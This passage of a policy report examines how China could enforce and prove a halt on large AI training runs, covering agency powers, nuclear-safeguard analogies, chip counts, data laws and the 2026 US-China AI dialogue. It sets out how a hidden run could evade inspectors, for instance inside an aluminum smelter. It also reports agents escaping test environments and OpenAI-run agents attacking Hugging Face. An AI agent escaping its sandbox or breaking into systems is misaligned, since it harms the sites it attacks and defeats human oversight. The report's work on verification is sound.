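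Chinese agencies would have many reasons to disagree over a training halt, because the data and powers it requires are spread among several of them. MIIT and the NDRC are also responsible for expanding the computing capacity that they would have to restrict. If the State Council merely asked the agencies to cooperate, a developer could exploit the gaps between them, for example by telling the CAC that a training run was routine maintenance of a filed model.

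The party has ways to settle such disputes. The CAC is the office of the party's cyberspace commission, which Xi Jinping chairs and which outranks the ministries. Eleven bodies issued the mining notice, yet provinces had begun closing mines before it appeared. Agency rivalry would probably weaken a halt more in its third year, when the leadership's attention had moved on, than in its first month.

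### The party's power over private companies

The party has repeatedly forced private companies to give up valuable business. In November 2020 regulators stopped what would have been the largest stock market listing in history, that of Ant Group, the payments company founded by Jack Ma, two days before trading was due to begin. In July 2021 the CAC ordered app stores to remove the ride-hailing app Didi, days after the company had listed in New York against the regulator's wishes. The same month Beijing banned for-profit tutoring in school subjects. New Oriental, one of the largest tutoring companies, dismissed about 60,000 people.

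The state also has people inside some companies. In 2021 a state-backed investor took a 1 percent stake in ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and got a seat on its board. A director could ask about training plans, but would not get live data from the machines just by sitting on the board.

These cases are good evidence that the party would accept heavy economic losses and that well-known companies would obey. The managers of DeepSeek and Alibaba know what happened to Ma. If Xi ordered the largest private developers to stop runs of 10²⁶ FLOP, they would very probably stop within weeks.

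Smaller operators would be harder to stop. Private tutors kept teaching in apartments after the 2021 tutoring ban, often for higher fees, and cryptocurrency miners also kept mining after they were banned. Neither group had a well-known brand to protect. If the halt set a low limit on training compute, many companies could afford the few hundred chips needed to exceed it, some of them smuggled, and Beijing would need regular inspections to catch violators.

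### State and military laboratories

Public institutes should be easy to stop because the government funds them and appoints their leaders. Many of their models serve narrow fields, but Qian found that some institutes, including Shanghai AI Lab, build general-purpose AI. These institutes could become more important during a halt if officials exempted their work as research in the national interest.

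The armed forces answer to the Central Military Commission, which Xi also chairs, not to the State Council, so a State Council license requirement would not apply to military laboratories without a separate military order. Civilian inspectors from MIIT or the NDRC would have no authority to enter a base. If Xi allowed a military training run to continue during a halt, no agency in China could overrule him.

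## How China could prove a halt to other governments

If Beijing announced that every Chinese developer had stopped training large models, most of the proof would come from its own registers, meter readings and inspection reports. Because the government keeping these records would be the one whose conduct was in doubt, foreign officials would have to ask whether the records were accurate and complete. Completeness is harder to check, because a secret data center would not appear in any register.

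Nuclear inspectors have faced the same difficulty since the early 1970s, and much of the work on checking AI agreements draws on their experience. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines what each of their tools offers for AI.

### How nuclear safeguards work

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna checks that countries without nuclear weapons do not use their civilian nuclear material to make them. Under its standard agreement, known by the document number INFCIRC/153, each country keeps its own accounts of nuclear material and reports them to the agency. Inspectors then compare each plant's books with the country's reports, count fuel rods, weigh containers and take samples for their own laboratories. From the figures they work out how much material is missing:

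missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Measurements of liquids and powders are never exact. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb. A large plant that recovers it from spent fuel can handle 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, so a one percent error there would amount to about ten bombs' worth. Inspectors therefore also seal containers and film storage halls between visits. Scher and colleagues cite agency figures of more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals around the world.

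This system works for material that a country has declared. Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969, and in the 1980s inspectors regularly visited its nuclear research center at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found the declared fuel in order. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go almost anywhere. They discovered a large secret program to enrich uranium, part of it in buildings at Tuwaitha that Iraq had never declared and the inspectors had never entered. Satellite images and a defector helped them find the program.

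The IAEA's board responded in 1997 by approving the Additional Protocol, which countries can add to the standard agreement. A country that accepts it must also declare its uranium mines, its research on nuclear fuel, its manufacture of centrifuge parts and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can ask to visit these places, and others they have questions about, with 24 hours' notice, or two hours' for a building on a site they are already inspecting. They can wipe surfaces to test for traces of enriched uranium.

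Access still depends on the country's consent. In 1993 the agency demanded to see two sites in North Korea where American satellite images suggested hidden nuclear waste. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty. Nobody could then establish how much plutonium it had, but few governments still believed its accounts. Baker and colleagues write in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that an AI agreement could likewise treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation.

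China has little experience of full nuclear safeguards on its own territory. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes it as one of five nuclear-weapon states, so it does not have to accept INFCIRC/153 inspections. It has instead given the IAEA a list of civilian facilities that the agency can choose from for inspection, and its version of the Additional Protocol is much narrower than the standard one. A verified AI halt would therefore require more of China than nuclear safeguards have.

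AI chips are easier to count than plutonium because each is a separate object and most have a serial number. But it is harder to check how they were used. A swab can reveal enriched uranium years later, while a chip looks the same whether it trained a forbidden model last month or answered customers' questions.

### Turning Chinese records into declarations

To follow the nuclear model, China would first name one office to keep the national records. MIIT is the obvious choice because it already runs the register of data centers. The office would declare China's developers, its computing sites and chips, its training runs, and the AI technology that Chinese companies have sent abroad.

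The CAC's filings would supply the names of most developers, but the names of laboratories that have never released anything would have to come from scientific papers, job advertisements, investors or intelligence services. Each algorithm filing also names a responsible employee, whom inspectors could interview. Foreign testers could use the CAC's test accounts to check whether a company had put a newly trained model into an old product. The company would need to explain any sudden jump in the product's ability, though improvements to the surrounding software might have caused it.

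To declare its sites and chips, China could start from MIIT's register and the 2025 national survey. Scher and colleagues would give each country 120 days to declare the location, type and number of its chips, their serial numbers where available, and the links between them, with updates at least every 90 days. Companies in Shanghai had five days to report how many chips they owned for the survey, so China could spend much of the 120 days collecting serial numbers and details of the links, which the survey apparently did not ask for.

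Inspectors could then apply the nuclear formula to each site. Suppose a data center starts with 100,000 chips, receives 12,000, ships out 2,000 and has certificates that inspectors watched 300 broken ones being destroyed. It should hold 109,700. If the inspectors count 106,400, 3,300 are missing. That many H100s, running at 35 percent of peak speed, would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about ten days. Scher and colleagues would count a broken chip as a working one until officials certify its destruction, since otherwise an owner could write off good chips and use them elsewhere.

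The lower the ceiling, the more accurate the count has to be. A 100-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP would use less than 2 percent of China's AI computing capacity, and one of 10²⁴ FLOP about 0.02 percent. A national count that was 99 percent complete would therefore help rule out the larger run but would be almost useless for ruling out the smaller one.

China could declare its training runs only if it first required developers to report each one before it starts. The export registrations would also list the foreign companies that receive Chinese model weights or code, which could help inspectors decide which data centers abroad to ask about.

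### Checking the declarations from outside

Foreign governments could check a Chinese chip count against sales records. Nvidia knows who first bought its chips, and American export licenses name the approved Chinese buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten think new chip production is fairly easy to monitor, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, and three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the fast memory that AI chips need.

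This check is weaker for chips that Huawei designs and Chinese factories produce. Inspectors would need access to those factories or would have to accept Beijing's production figures. Sales records also don't show where smuggled chips go after the first buyer. Scher and colleagues think that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, so even a perfect list of legal sales would probably miss at least enough chips for several large training clusters.

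Satellite images work best on sites above about 10 MW that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out deliberately hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. They note that the 10 MW figure comes from a single public study and that intelligence agencies may do better. They put the upper limit for any hidden cluster at roughly a million chips, based on the number of chips with no traceable owner.

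Power data would come mainly from the Chinese grid companies. Outsiders could compare it with satellite images of transmission lines and of the heat from buildings. Scher and colleagues consider electricity figures less sensitive than most other evidence, which should make them easier to share. They rate the figures as very useful to foreign inspectors for clusters of 10,000 chips or more, and give them no role for smaller clusters.

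People could provide evidence that the machines cannot. Scher and colleagues rate whistleblower programs as very useful to foreign inspectors for clusters of almost any size, but interviews as only somewhat useful. A whistleblower comes forward without the state's knowledge, whereas an engineer the state sends to an interview has had time to prepare.

When the evidence conflicts, inspectors have to visit the site. Chinese records would save them much of the time this takes. The energy-review file gives the expected power use, the register gives the operator, and a list of cards like Xiamen's gives the number and model of chips in each server. An inspector could compare these records with the racks and the power meter. But foreign governments would have to send their own inspectors, because Chinese checks on data centers rely heavily on what the companies report.

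### What the published proposals ask for

The eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare focus more on controlling chips that inspectors already know about than on finding hidden ones. In 2025, Baker and colleagues, Scher and colleagues, and Harack, Trager and colleagues (in *Verification for International AI Governance*) published particularly detailed proposals. A fourth proposal, Plan A, comes from the AI Futures Project, which publishes AI forecasts. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) analyzes Plan A.

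| Proposal | What national authorities would have to do | Preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues | Protect whistleblowers, permit interviews, and allow monitoring devices in data centers | Little for the checks that rely on people. The technical ones need research first, with no date given |
| Harack and colleagues | Have checking devices installed in data centers and help build a shared data center | About five years of serious effort |
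| Scher and colleagues | Register every cluster above 16 H100s, move small clusters into monitored buildings, and host American and Chinese inspectors | 120 days for the register, and about two years to bring the smallest clusters under monitoring |
| Plan A | Declare computing power, let inspectors count chips, and confine training to audited clusters | An agreement in 2029 and a pause in 2035 |

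Baker and colleagues divide the problem into checking that declared computing was used as claimed, and checking that there is no undeclared computing. They then describe six largely independent ways of doing both:

1. Security features inside the chips could log what the chips do.
2. Devices on the network cables could record the data that chips exchange.
3. Sensors could measure power use and other physical signs of activity.
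4. Whistleblowers could report violations.
5. Inspectors could interview staff.
6. Intelligence agencies could continue their own work.

In principle, a full version of any one of these could be enough. The features inside chips would reveal the most, but they work only if both governments trust the chip. The US government would have little reason to trust a log from a Huawei chip, and Chinese officials reportedly already worry about hidden vulnerabilities in Nvidia chips. External devices avoid some of this problem because both governments could examine them before they are installed.

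Inspectors could use the sensors to compare the computation a data center performed with what its operator declared. Suppose power readings from a hall of 10,000 chips suggest about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a month. The operator declares chatbot work totaling 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and provides enough detail for inspectors to rerun a sample of the jobs on chips they trust. If the sample matches, 10²⁴ FLOP remain unexplained, enough for a run banned under Scher and colleagues' ceiling. That gap is only 11 percent of the total, so the error in the power estimate would have to be smaller than that to reveal it. Baker and colleagues list this kind of estimate among the unsolved research problems.

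Harack and colleagues judge that if governments adopted rules on data center computing today, they could not verify compliance, but that they could after five years of serious effort. Their scheme places narrow-purpose checking hardware in each country's data centers. It also needs one "mutually verified" data center, whose hardware and software both sides have examined, to analyze the evidence without revealing the secrets in it. Governments would have to agree on who builds this shared center and where, and Harack and colleagues consider neutral ground as one option.

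They also make deliberately pessimistic assumptions. For example, they suppose that developers will be able to spread a training run across distant data centers with little loss of speed. If developers can do this, inspectors would have to monitor small data centers as well as large ones.

Scher and colleagues propose starting inspections before the technology is ready. On the first day of their agreement, officials would go to every cluster above 10,000 H100s to stop anyone from removing chips. By day 10 they would monitor clusters above 1,000, and by day 100 those above 100. Each training run above 10²² FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either side could refuse. Where inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

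A less drastic option is to slow the connections between chips, because fast connections matter much more for training than for answering customers' questions. With slow cables between servers, a data center could keep running existing models but could not easily train a large new one. Scher and colleagues cite estimates that it would take two to five years to develop chip-based controls that could withstand a state trying to cheat in secret. Until then, a verified halt is possible but expensive, because it requires inspectors in data centers, restricted cables or idle machines.

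A weakness of the draft is that China and the United States could each block "challenge inspections", which are short-notice visits to suspected sites, on their own territory. The country must admit the inspectors within 24 hours, but the agreement's executive council has to approve each inspection by consensus, and at first the two countries would be its only members. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the draft uses as a model, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote against it, though no member requested one in the convention's first 25 years.

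Plan A would have a five-year pause, from 2035 to 2040. *Agreements Have a Clock* points out that both countries would keep accumulating computing power during the pause, so a secret program could reach the frozen frontier in less and less time. If a country could hide a fixed 2 percent of its chips and its total capacity doubled every year, a secret run that took 100 days at the start would take about three days at the end. To keep the risk constant, inspectors would have to detect smaller and smaller hidden shares of the chips. Scher and colleagues would let the council limit chip production for a similar reason.

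### A hidden run of 33,000 chips

If a Chinese developer secretly started a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP during a halt, it would need about 33,000 Nvidia-class chips and 46 MW of power for 100 days. At the price Scher and colleagues give for H100s, the chips would cost about $1 billion. The developer could use published work on verification to prepare for the checks described above, a risk Scher acknowledges.

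The chance of discovering a violation depends on whether Beijing is being deceived or is helping to hide it, and on whether the chips are at a secret site or in a declared data center.

| Record or check | Secret site, company acting alone | Secret site, with Beijing's help | Declared data center |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAC filings | Nothing before release | Nothing before release | Nothing before release |
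| Electricity records | Very useful | Beijing could alter them | Show only a busy site |
| Chip sales records | Useful, but smuggled chips are missing | Useful for Nvidia chips and weak for Chinese ones | Of little use, since the chips are declared |
| Satellites | Would probably find a new building | Could miss chips inside an existing plant | Of little use, since the site is known |
| Whistleblowers | Useful | The best hope, but at great personal risk | Useful |
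| Inspection | Finding the chips is proof | Finding the chips is proof, if Beijing admits the inspectors | Needs devices in the hall or reruns of declared jobs |

If the company acted alone, Chinese institutions would hold the best evidence. The grid company's records would include a customer drawing 46 MW day and night, but MIIT's register would list no data center at that address and the energy reviewers would have no file for one. An official who compared the three sets of records would have good reason to send an inspector. The company could avoid the grid by generating its own electricity, as some Bitcoin miners did, but a private power station of that size is conspicuous too. A competent Chinese search would very probably find the training run before it finished, and Beijing could then show foreign governments the site and the evidence that led to it.

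If Beijing were helping, it could falsify all these records together. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services could probably find data centers of around 10,000 chips, so a new building for 33,000 would risk detection. An existing factory would hide them better. An aluminum smelter that makes 300,000 tonnes a year draws about 460 MW and gives off a lot of heat. It could cut its output by a tenth and use the electricity saved to run the chips, with almost no change in satellite images or power meter readings. Scher and colleagues therefore suggest sending inspectors to all aluminum smelters. But their draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country, and China has far more than 20 smelters.

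The chips and the staff would be harder to conceal than the electricity. If the project smuggled in 33,000 chips, they would equal 3 to 33 percent of all the H100s that Scher and colleagues estimate have been smuggled into China so far, and American investigators might already be following part of that trade. Using Chinese chips would avoid this risk. DeepSeek's V3 paper lists 199 authors and Moonshot's Kimi K2 paper lists 168. A secret project could manage with fewer people, but foreign agencies would probably notice if several dozen well-known engineers changed jobs or stopped publishing at once. Some of the engineers might also agree with the reasons for the halt.

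Inspectors who reached the site would only need to find the chips, because the draft bans any undeclared cluster above 16 H100s, whatever it is computing. The operator could wipe the software within 24 hours, but moving 33,000 chips would be much harder, since they fill more than 4,000 servers weighing over 500 tonnes in total. Officials could search every vehicle that left the site in the meantime.

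Timing would be the main problem. If the run began the day after a quarterly declaration, the next declaration would not be due until the run was about 90 percent complete, and the same government would write it. The IAEA aims to detect the loss of separated plutonium within about a month, because a country could quickly make a weapon from it. Other governments would need to detect a training run at least that quickly, because once it ends the developer can copy the model onto an ordinary disk.

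A hidden training run inside a declared data center would need no secret building or smuggled chips. The operator of a site with 100,000 chips could report that all of them were serving customers and use a third for training. Electricity records and the register would still match the declaration. Hourly records of each customer's use, like those Xiamen's platform collects, could raise suspicion, but proof would require network devices or power sensors in the data center, or inspectors who could rerun the declared jobs. Connecting the chips with slow cables would prevent the run, so this may be the most practical protection for large declared sites until the monitoring devices are ready.

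On this evidence, Chinese records would be most useful against companies that defied Beijing. If Beijing itself cheated, the records would help mainly by committing it to detailed claims that outsiders could test. For example, a smelter's earlier output figures would make a sudden 10% drop harder to explain.

### Chinese secrecy and data laws

Several Chinese laws would stop a company from giving foreign inspectors this information on its own initiative. Article 36 of the Data Security Law of 2021 bars companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement bodies without official approval. Serious violations carry fines of up to 5 million yuan. The Personal Information Protection Law has a similar rule, which could cover interview notes and employment records. Companies must also pass a CAC security assessment before sending "important data" abroad.

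The State Secrets Law covers secrets in science, technology and economic development, so officials could classify a national list of AI chips. The 2025 computing survey already forbade companies to share its data with outsiders. The revised Counter-Espionage Law of 2023 also protects unclassified documents and data that relate to national security and interests. An engineer who answered a foreign inspector's questions about a data center could be breaking that law.

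These laws restrict companies and individuals much more than they restrict the government. Article 36 requires the authorities to handle foreign requests under treaties or on the basis of equality and mutual benefit. A treaty approved by the national legislature, with a domestic law to carry it out, could authorize all the transfers a halt requires.

Beijing has already relaxed such rules under pressure. For more than a decade it refused to let the American audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, inspect the files of Chinese accounting firms, partly citing state secrecy. In December 2020 Congress passed a law threatening to remove Chinese companies from American stock exchanges. The two sides reached an agreement in August 2022. That December, after weeks of inspections in Hong Kong, the regulator announced that it had complete access for the first time. But the agreement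 concerned the accounts of companies that wanted American investors, and companies could choose to leave the exchanges, an option that a halt could not offer. Two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies had announced that they would leave the New York exchange.

Whistleblowers are a harder case. Scher and colleagues would require every government to protect people who report violations, and other governments to offer them asylum. Chinese criminal law punishes passing state secrets to foreign organizations with prison terms of up to life. Beijing would have to exempt reports about the halt from that law, and potential whistleblowers would have to trust the exemption.

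### Trade secrets, military bases and spying

Developers would object to foreign inspectors for commercial reasons. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, anyone planning a training run above 10²² FLOP would have to show officials all their training code and data, though inspectors could not take storage devices or data away. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which published Harack and colleagues' report, compares the problem to checking the Coca-Cola formula. A scheme that works for traffic statistics would be impractical for secrets this valuable.

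Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that new tools could make AI rules credible without requiring companies or states to expose their secrets. Verifying a halt requires less disclosure than verifying most AI rules. An inspector needs to know a lot about a model to check that a company is training it safely, but to check that the company is not training at all, the inspector needs to know only what the chips are doing, and does not need to see any code if they are off.

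Inspections of military sites could borrow from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets a government cover sensitive equipment and remove papers beforehand, and lets inspectors choose at random which rooms to enter. On a base that supposedly has no AI chips, they could examine the power supply, the cooling and a random selection of rooms without reading anything on a screen. A base that openly has AI chips is much harder to inspect, because its commanders would have to show that they were not training a large model while keeping their actual work secret. Scher and colleagues would allow more automatic monitoring and fewer foreign visitors at such sites. Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep AI hardware away from sensitive places where possible.

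Each side would also suspect the other of using inspections to spy. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's government. Chinese officials could reasonably fear the same, and a register of data center locations would also give an attacker a list of targets. Scher and colleagues partly intend this vulnerability. They argue that bringing chips together makes them easier to disable if a country breaks the agreement, and their draft allows military strikes as a last resort. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar risk in 1991, when they exchanged the coordinates of their strategic weapons under a classified part of the START I treaty.

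### Equal checks in the United States

China is unlikely to open its data centers to inspectors unless the United States does the same. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, Chinese inspectors would work inside American data centers and could veto training runs there. The United States would have to declare its chips within the same 120 days as China, although it has no national register to start from.

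American law would have to change as well. Export rules treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, so a Chinese inspector might need a Commerce Department license to look inside an American server. The 1998 law that put the Chemical Weapons Convention into effect in the United States let the president refuse any inspection that might threaten national security. If Congress added that clause to an AI agreement, Beijing would almost certainly claim the same right for its bases.

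The United States has accepted foreign inspectors before, even at weapons plants. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, Soviet inspectors were stationed outside a missile plant in Magna, Utah, and American inspectors outside one at Votkinsk, in Russia. For up to 13 years, they could check large vehicles leaving the plants but could not go inside. Inspectors posted outside a data center could similarly monitor its power lines and catch chips leaving by truck, but they could not tell whether the machines inside were training a model.

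## What Beijing and Washington have said and agreed

China and the United States have no agreement to inspect each other's data centers, and neither government appears to have publicly proposed a halt to AI training. They resumed official talks about AI risks in 2026. Trump and Xi met three times that year, in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. After the May meeting, China's foreign ministry confirmed that the two leaders had agreed to hold talks on AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

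### The September summit

Xi visited Washington from September 23 to 25, 2026, and the two governments then published separate accounts of the results. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both on AI, and Mint's *US-China AI hotline* quotes the Chinese foreign ministry on the wording.

| Point | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
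| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next round | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| New channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Terminology | Both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | China "respects the US side's wording" |
| Limits on training | None | None |

Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI of every kind, including today's chatbots, so the dialogue covers AI in general despite its American name. Proposals for a halt use the term more narrowly, for a future AI far more capable than people.

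According to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent lead the AI talks under the two countries' trade consultations and had held a first session by September 28.

The Chinese delegation to earlier talks, in Geneva in May 2024, included the NDRC, the CAC and MIIT, according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024). Those agencies oversee the energy reviews, the filings and the register of data centers, so their officials could answer most of the questions a halt raises. It is unclear whether they are part of the new dialogue. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, note that the Geneva meeting stalled and want both governments to send technical experts along with senior officials.

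### The November meeting

On November 10, Bessent said in New York that he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange could help the CAC add tests for dangerous skills to its model filing process.

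The most useful tests are the hardest to share. The NSA keeps its hacking tests secret, and handing them to Beijing would reveal which kinds of attack worry Washington. Chinese developers could also train their models on the test questions. The two sides could more easily compare general methods, such as how many attempts to give a model, or how to distinguish a model that cannot help an attacker from one that refuses to. Even a full exchange would cover only finished models, so officials would learn nothing about a training run in progress.

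Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) gives the account of Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. It includes one sentence from Xi on AI, calling on the two countries to coordinate against security risks and keep AI under human control. Trump listed super intelligence, along with farm products and energy, as an area for more cooperation.

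Trump went a little further in a television interview the same day. He said he and Xi agreed on the need for at least "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

Bessent made the most specific claim a day later, saying the two presidents agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Reuters via AsiaOne, 2026). He describes the scope first as "any military decisions" and then as "major military actions". A drone that chose its own target in a border skirmish would violate the first version but perhaps not the second. Xinhua's account does not mention a military agreement.

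In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that people must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments recorded this in their accounts of the meeting. Rules of this kind apply to the use of AI, so a government could follow them strictly while training a model of any size.

Neither Xinhua's account nor the Reuters report mentions a formal session of the AI dialogue in Shenzhen or an exchange of testing methods, so it is unclear whether the promised November round took place as a separate meeting. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

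### What the incident channel needs

The two governments have not published a definition of an AI incident. Some people compare the incident channel to the Cold War "red telephone", but it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough to justify using it or what each side would tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Americans had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

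Experts interviewed by VOA, a US government-funded broadcaster, suggested more concrete triggers. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson would distinguish accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorized access to websites or other online systems in either country.

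Triolo argues that both governments would have to require major AI companies to report serious incidents at home before they could agree on a threshold for notifying each other. Suppose that an agent being tested by a company in Hangzhou escapes and gets into the network of a hospital in Ohio. The company's engineers are probably the first people who could explain the attack, but if no law requires them to tell Chinese officials, they may investigate quietly for days. Meanwhile, the hospital may suspect a Chinese government attack, and an official in Beijing who is asked about it can truthfully say that he knows nothing.

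Finding the cause can take time even when a company is trying. From July 11 to 13, 2026, agents running on OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI discovered only on July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). A duty to report within hours would not have helped that week, because OpenAI did not yet know it had anything to report. The two governments would therefore also need a way to ask each other's companies to check their logs.

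### Existing reporting duties

China already has several rules of the kind Triolo describes, although officials wrote most of them for other purposes:

- **Cybersecurity incidents.** Under CAC rules in force since November 1, 2025, operators of critical infrastructure must report serious incidents within an hour, and most other companies within four hours.
- **Illegal content and use.** The 2023 measures on generative AI require a provider to report illegal output, and users who break the law with its service, to the authorities.
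- **Security flaws.** Since 2021, makers of software and network equipment have had two days to report newly discovered flaws in their products to MIIT.

In early 2025 the government also added AI security to the risks in its national emergency plan.

Together these rules would cover many AI incidents that do damage inside China. If an agent took a Chinese hospital offline, the hospital would have to report it. It is less clear whether the agent's developer would also have to report, because the cybersecurity rules are aimed at the company whose own network suffers the incident. A developer whose agent broke into a foreign website might conclude that it did not have to tell the CAC. If an agent escaped from its test environment and was caught before doing any harm, the incident would probably fall outside all three rules, although it might be the most important warning.

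In the United States, the October 2026 federal guidance on control incidents is voluntary. California requires large developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, but the reports go to a state office. China is therefore closer to meeting Triolo's condition and could meet it by extending the CAC's existing rules to AI developers.

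Even a good channel would do little to verify a halt, because a secret training run that goes smoothly causes no incident to report. The channel would help mostly by accident, for example if a company reporting an escaped agent had to reveal a powerful unreleased model that no CAC filing would show.

The Cold War hotline had the same limit. It gave neither side any information about how many missiles the other had. Washington and Moscow opened it in 1963 and agreed in 1971 to notify each other of nuclear accidents. They accepted limits on their missiles only in 1972, and relied on satellites and a separate commission to deal with questions of compliance. But the hotline accustomed the two governments to urgent, factual messages about dangerous weapons, and the AI channel might do the same.

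### Liu Chong's proposal

The Chinese proposal closest to a halt comes from Liu Chong, a researcher at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank tied to the Ministry of State Security. In an article, he proposes that China and the United States agree on shared terms, including terms for when training should be slowed or halted. Neither side would have to share its models' parameters.

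Shared terms would give officials on both sides the same answer to whether fine-tuning a released model counts as training, and whether a run that a company stops and restarts counts as one run or two. The two sides might also agree in advance on warning signs that should lead a developer to pause, such as a model copying itself to an outside server during testing. Each government could then apply the terms to its own companies and tell the other what it had done. Keeping the parameters secret would remove one of the developers' main objections.

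But a shared vocabulary would not bind either government, and Washington would still need its own evidence that a run had stopped. Liu's idea would be a first step in the verification schemes described in the previous section, which all assume that the two governments mean the same thing by a training run.

A think tank article is weak evidence of what Xi wants. CICIR's researchers advise the leadership, and the institute's link to the security ministry makes it unlikely to publish something that officials had ruled out. Liu's article therefore suggests that people in the Chinese system can discuss slowing or halting training in public. But Chinese think tanks also float ideas to see how foreigners react, and officials can easily disown them. Given the ministry link, the article could also be meant to make China look reasonable abroad. The same idea in an official text would be much stronger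 evidence, but Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting contains nothing like it.

### China's official positions

China's main official text on international AI policy is the Global AI Governance Action Plan, released in Shanghai in July 2025. The plan calls for risk assessment, graded management, a testing system, and shared information about threats and emergencies. These would all help governments that later wanted a halt, but the plan doesn't propose one. It also calls for building data centers and computing power faster around the world.

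On the day of the release, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China wanted to base in Shanghai. Beijing presented it mainly as a way to spread the benefits of AI, especially to developing countries. The IAEA has a very different purpose, and an organization whose members join to get access to AI would be an awkward place to put inspectors who shut down training.

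Beijing also wants the United Nations to have the central role in AI governance. In September 2026, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the talks with Washington an "important pathway" toward AI that benefits everyone, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

Chinese leaders' most frequent statement about AI is that it must remain under human control. The principle appeared in China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, and Xi repeated it in Washington and Shenzhen. In Washington he applied it to the development of AI as well as its use, according to Arab News' *US, China to set up ‘communication channel’ for AI incidents*. A government could cite the principle to justify stopping a training run whose result it did not expect to control, or it could cite it while adding an off switch to its models and continuing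 to train.

Two older statements come closer to the idea of a pause. In July 2023 Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council that people must be able to press a pause button at critical moments. At Davos in January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang compared AI to a car, saying that nobody can step on the accelerator with confidence if the brakes don't work. His comparison treats good brakes as a reason to drive faster. Both men argued for the ability to stop, but neither said that anyone should stop now.

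These positions match Beijing's domestic policy, which combines closer supervision with support for larger training runs. Beijing has left itself room to support a halt later but has not publicly asked for one.

### Washington's position

The American position is clearer because Trump has stated it repeatedly. Before the September summit he wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and added, "That is China's position also." Chinese officials did not describe their position that way. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) and other reports quote Trump as saying, just after Xi's visit, that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". On November 19, the day he mentioned minimum guardrails, he also said he opposed strong regulation of super intelligence and would not allow it.

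The next day, he linked this refusal to competition with China. According to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), he said the two countries could set up safeguards together, but also that "Whoever wins SI wins."

His officials want to keep the talks narrow. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, welcomed the dialogue but warned that it must not "drift toward global governance", and rejected what he called a globalist scheme of control. He would presumably see an inspectorate modeled on the IAEA as such a scheme. He and Guo therefore disagree about who should set the rules, and a bilateral arrangement would be easier to reconcile with both positions than a UN agency.

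MacCarthy and Schonander also prefer modest talks, in which the two governments would exchange technical practices without negotiating an arms control agreement and would leave export controls and open-source policy off the agenda. This would make the talks easier to sustain, but a halt could hardly avoid either subject. Inspectors would need to know where the chips are, and developers can keep adapting open models after large training runs stop.

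### Suspicion on both sides

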